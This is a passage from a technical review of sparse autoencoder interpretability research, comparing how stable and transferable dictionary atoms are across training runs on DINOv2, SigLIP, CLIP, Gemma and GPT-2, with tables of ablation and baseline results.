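The weights in each row of W are non-negative and sum to one. This keeps atoms away from directions that no image produces, where an edit might switch on a normally inactive pathway. On DINOv2, stability rose to 0.927, while the share of variation reproduced was almost the same as with TopK (89.3% compared with 89.5%).

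Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the archetypal runs all started from the same atoms. Before training, each atom is one of the cluster centres, and every run uses the same centres. The runs may therefore agree at the end because none has moved far. If such agreement counted as stability, one could make any SAE perfectly stable by always using the same seed and data order. Runs that start from different points and become more alike would provide evidence about the model.

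To separate the constraint from the starting point, they gave an ordinary SAE the same cluster centres. They used DINOv2 patches from photographs of rabbits and measured the distance between two runs, which is one minus the stability:

| SAE | Starting atoms | Distance between runs | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% |
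| Ordinary | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The shared start accounts for the whole improvement, and the constraint makes the agreement worse. In a further test on Pythia 160M, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs random starts. The runs became more alike, but more slowly than runs of ordinary SAEs. By a similar measure, the distance between them fell to about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary ones.

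They also point out that cosines can be misleading if the activations have a large average. The atoms (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. The DINOv2 cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.30 with each other before centring and about zero afterwards.

The vision experiment covers one class of image and one set of training settings, and the test with random starts used only a language model. The objection is still strong enough that 0.927 shouldn't count as evidence that the atoms belong to DINOv2, but it doesn't affect Fel and colleagues' other results. In one test, they made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own atom. Archetypal SAEs detected the objects with about 95% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK.

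### Does an ablation carry over?

Comparing directions leaves out when the atoms are active. Two atoms can have the same decoder direction but respond to different patches, in which case removing them will have different effects. In November 2026, Li therefore compared the effects themselves. The test removes an atom from a layer of a vision transformer and records the change δ in all the final tokens. It then does the same with the atom's partner from another SAE, which gives a change δ′, and calculates

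error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A partner whose removal has the right effect at half the size just passes.

Li trained five SAEs for each of several combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, sampled 128 atoms from each, and tested 2,560 pairs per combination:

| Model and layer (of 12) | Atoms | Pairs that pass | Atoms that pass in all four other SAEs |
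|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | not computed |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |

The second row comes from the data used to design the test. When Li shuffled the partners at random in the other three settings, none of 4,608 pairs passed. The agreement is therefore real, but it varies so much that researchers need to measure it for their own dictionary. The low figure for layer 6 may not be due to depth alone, because those SAEs averaged 552 atoms per token, compared with 76 for the smaller dictionary at layer 11.

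Similar directions were not enough. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. A cheaper check compares what the two atoms add to the tokens at the edited layer:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two atoms' strengths across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c is 0.95 and r is 1, the error rises from 0.20 to 0.67 as ρ falls from 0.95 to 0.7. With a limit of 0.25, this check disagreed with the full test on at most 34 of 2,560 pairs. In one persistent exception, the layer error was 0.178 and the output error was 0.451, so later layers can magnify a small difference.

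An atom's label may not carry over to another SAE, even when the result of ablating it does. Li tried to name the atoms using the outlines of objects in the COCO photographs, but more than 90% got no name. COCO's object categories were too coarse to show whether an atom keeps its meaning in another SAE.

The landing model's dictionary is small and describes the last layer, which is encouraging. But it was fitted with K-SVD, which none of these studies tested. Refitting the dictionary from several random starts would show how many of the 512 atoms recur, and whether removing a recurring atom moves the corners the same way each time.

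### Random directions as a baseline

An atom could also pass a test because the test is too easy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) checks this with SAEs whose decoder directions stay at, or near, their random starting values. These are the results for the language model Gemma-2-2B:

| Decoder | Variation reproduced | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
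| Frozen at random directions | 43.0% | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Kept near random directions | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |

Sparse probing picks the atom that best distinguishes examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, and measures how accurately a probe can classify text from that atom alone. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and the frozen SAE achieved about three quarters of the trained SAE's improvement over that. Causal editing copies atom strengths from one word to another. A good edit, for example, makes the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts about Paris unchanged.

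A good probing score, like a successful edit, is weak evidence for the individual directions. But the frozen SAE is only partly random, because its encoder still learns when each atom should be active. The encoder could learn to detect positive reviews and record them along an arbitrary direction, which would be enough for sparse probing. The editing test also trains a mask to select which atoms to copy, so it can find a useful combination among more than 70,000 atoms.

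The third row is less damaging than it looks. "Near" means a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. An atom can meet that condition and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so the atoms could learn a lot while staying near their starting directions. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible cosine to 0.31, and the editing score was still 0.681.

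For vision, the paper compares trained and untrained SAEs for four layers of CLIP, using images that activate rarely active atoms at different strengths. Some trained atoms in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, so the difference was "not always sharp". The images were not rated blind, so the comparison is a reason for caution about interpreting pictures rather than a measurement. Untrained atoms can still produce coherent pictures because even a random direction in the activity of a trained model like CLIP may respond to similar images.

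The paper presents its results as a criticism of current tests, not of SAEs in general, and Li's experiment supports that distinction. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so a test that requires the same effect in another trained SAE is much harder to pass by chance.

### Comparing atoms with labels and captions

Human labels provide a standard from outside the dictionary. Klotz and colleagues matched up to three atoms to each of 312 attributes of birds and 80 kinds of everyday object, in SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2. Their test on edited images used 2,933 pairs of bird photographs and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, with the score

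score = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

The change is 1 if the matched atoms switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 otherwise. If they switch on in 40% of the pairs that add their attribute, switch off in 30% of the pairs that remove it, and never do the reverse, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on the edit test. An existing measure, based on how alike the images that activate an atom look, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. The edit test is therefore better at detecting whether training has achieved anything. But it depends only on when atoms are active, so an SAE with a trained encoder and random decoder directions might also pass, which would make it a more demanding control than an untrained one.

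Linear probes on the same activity matched the labels much better than the atoms did. The models therefore contained information about attributes that no small group of atoms captured. Similarly, a model may contain information about haze even if its landing dictionary has no haze atom.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used captions instead of a fixed list of labels. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model describe each square. A language model read the descriptions for five images that strongly activated an atom, along with the atom's activity in each square, and proposed a concept. It then used this concept to predict the activity on ten other images. The atom's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

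The researchers tested 27 combinations of SAE design, vision model and dataset. The SAEs reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variation, but their average caption scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. The scores also didn't correlate strongly with any of the usual measures, including the one based on similar-looking images. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a person could describe the atoms.

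Low caption scores are harder to interpret, because a caption may leave out the texture or edge that activates the atom. In a study with 16 people, the model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.62, but the study covered two atoms and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

In the simplest SAE design, about half of all atoms were active at once, although SAEs are meant to be sparse. Its measure of similarity between atoms was 0.2111 for two different vision models on all three datasets. This match would be unlikely if training had moved the atoms far, so they may have stayed close to a shared random start. These SAEs still reproduced at least 93% of the variation on those two models.

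### What recurs when single atoms do not

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. A dictionary can be useful in this sense without being unique. For example, the runway monitor's AUROC would be unchanged even if another dictionary did as well with different atoms. Uniqueness matters more when an engineer uses the names of the missing atoms to explain a failure.

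A stronger defence is that the atoms that vary between runs may matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. They counted an atom as recurring in another SAE if that SAE contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, an atom recurred in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. Many atoms recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

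Removing stable atoms damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number compensated for unstable atoms being active less than half as often. Unstable atoms also responded more often to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. One practical response is to combine dictionaries from several runs, keeping the atoms that recur most often. An SAE built this way reproduced nearly as much of the variation after brief further training.

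Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable atoms of different runs lie in much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. The two-neuron example shows how this can happen. The two dictionaries divide the same plane differently, so the effect of removing one atom depends on the dictionary, but removing both atoms lowers the output from 1 to 0 in either case.

The subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a two-dimensional plane. By one measure, the unstable atoms occupied around 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large. The subspace may recur across dictionaries without corresponding to anything as specific as "runway edge".

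Li's results also count against the simplest version of this defence, in which one SAE splits an atom of another into several parts. Replacing an atom with a weighted combination of all the atoms in the other SAE raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best setting. But this test still starts from a single atom, so it doesn't show whether removing a group of atoms from one SAE has the same effect as removing the corresponding group from another.

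For the landing model, that comparison depends on which features the unstable atoms mix. If they mix edges with markings, every dictionary will still have a content group, and removing it should move the corners similarly. If they mix edges with the satellite palette, each run may divide content from style differently. To test this, one could fit ten dictionaries from different random starts, sort the atoms in each into content and style by their activity across the image sources, and compare how far the corners move when all the style atoms are removed.
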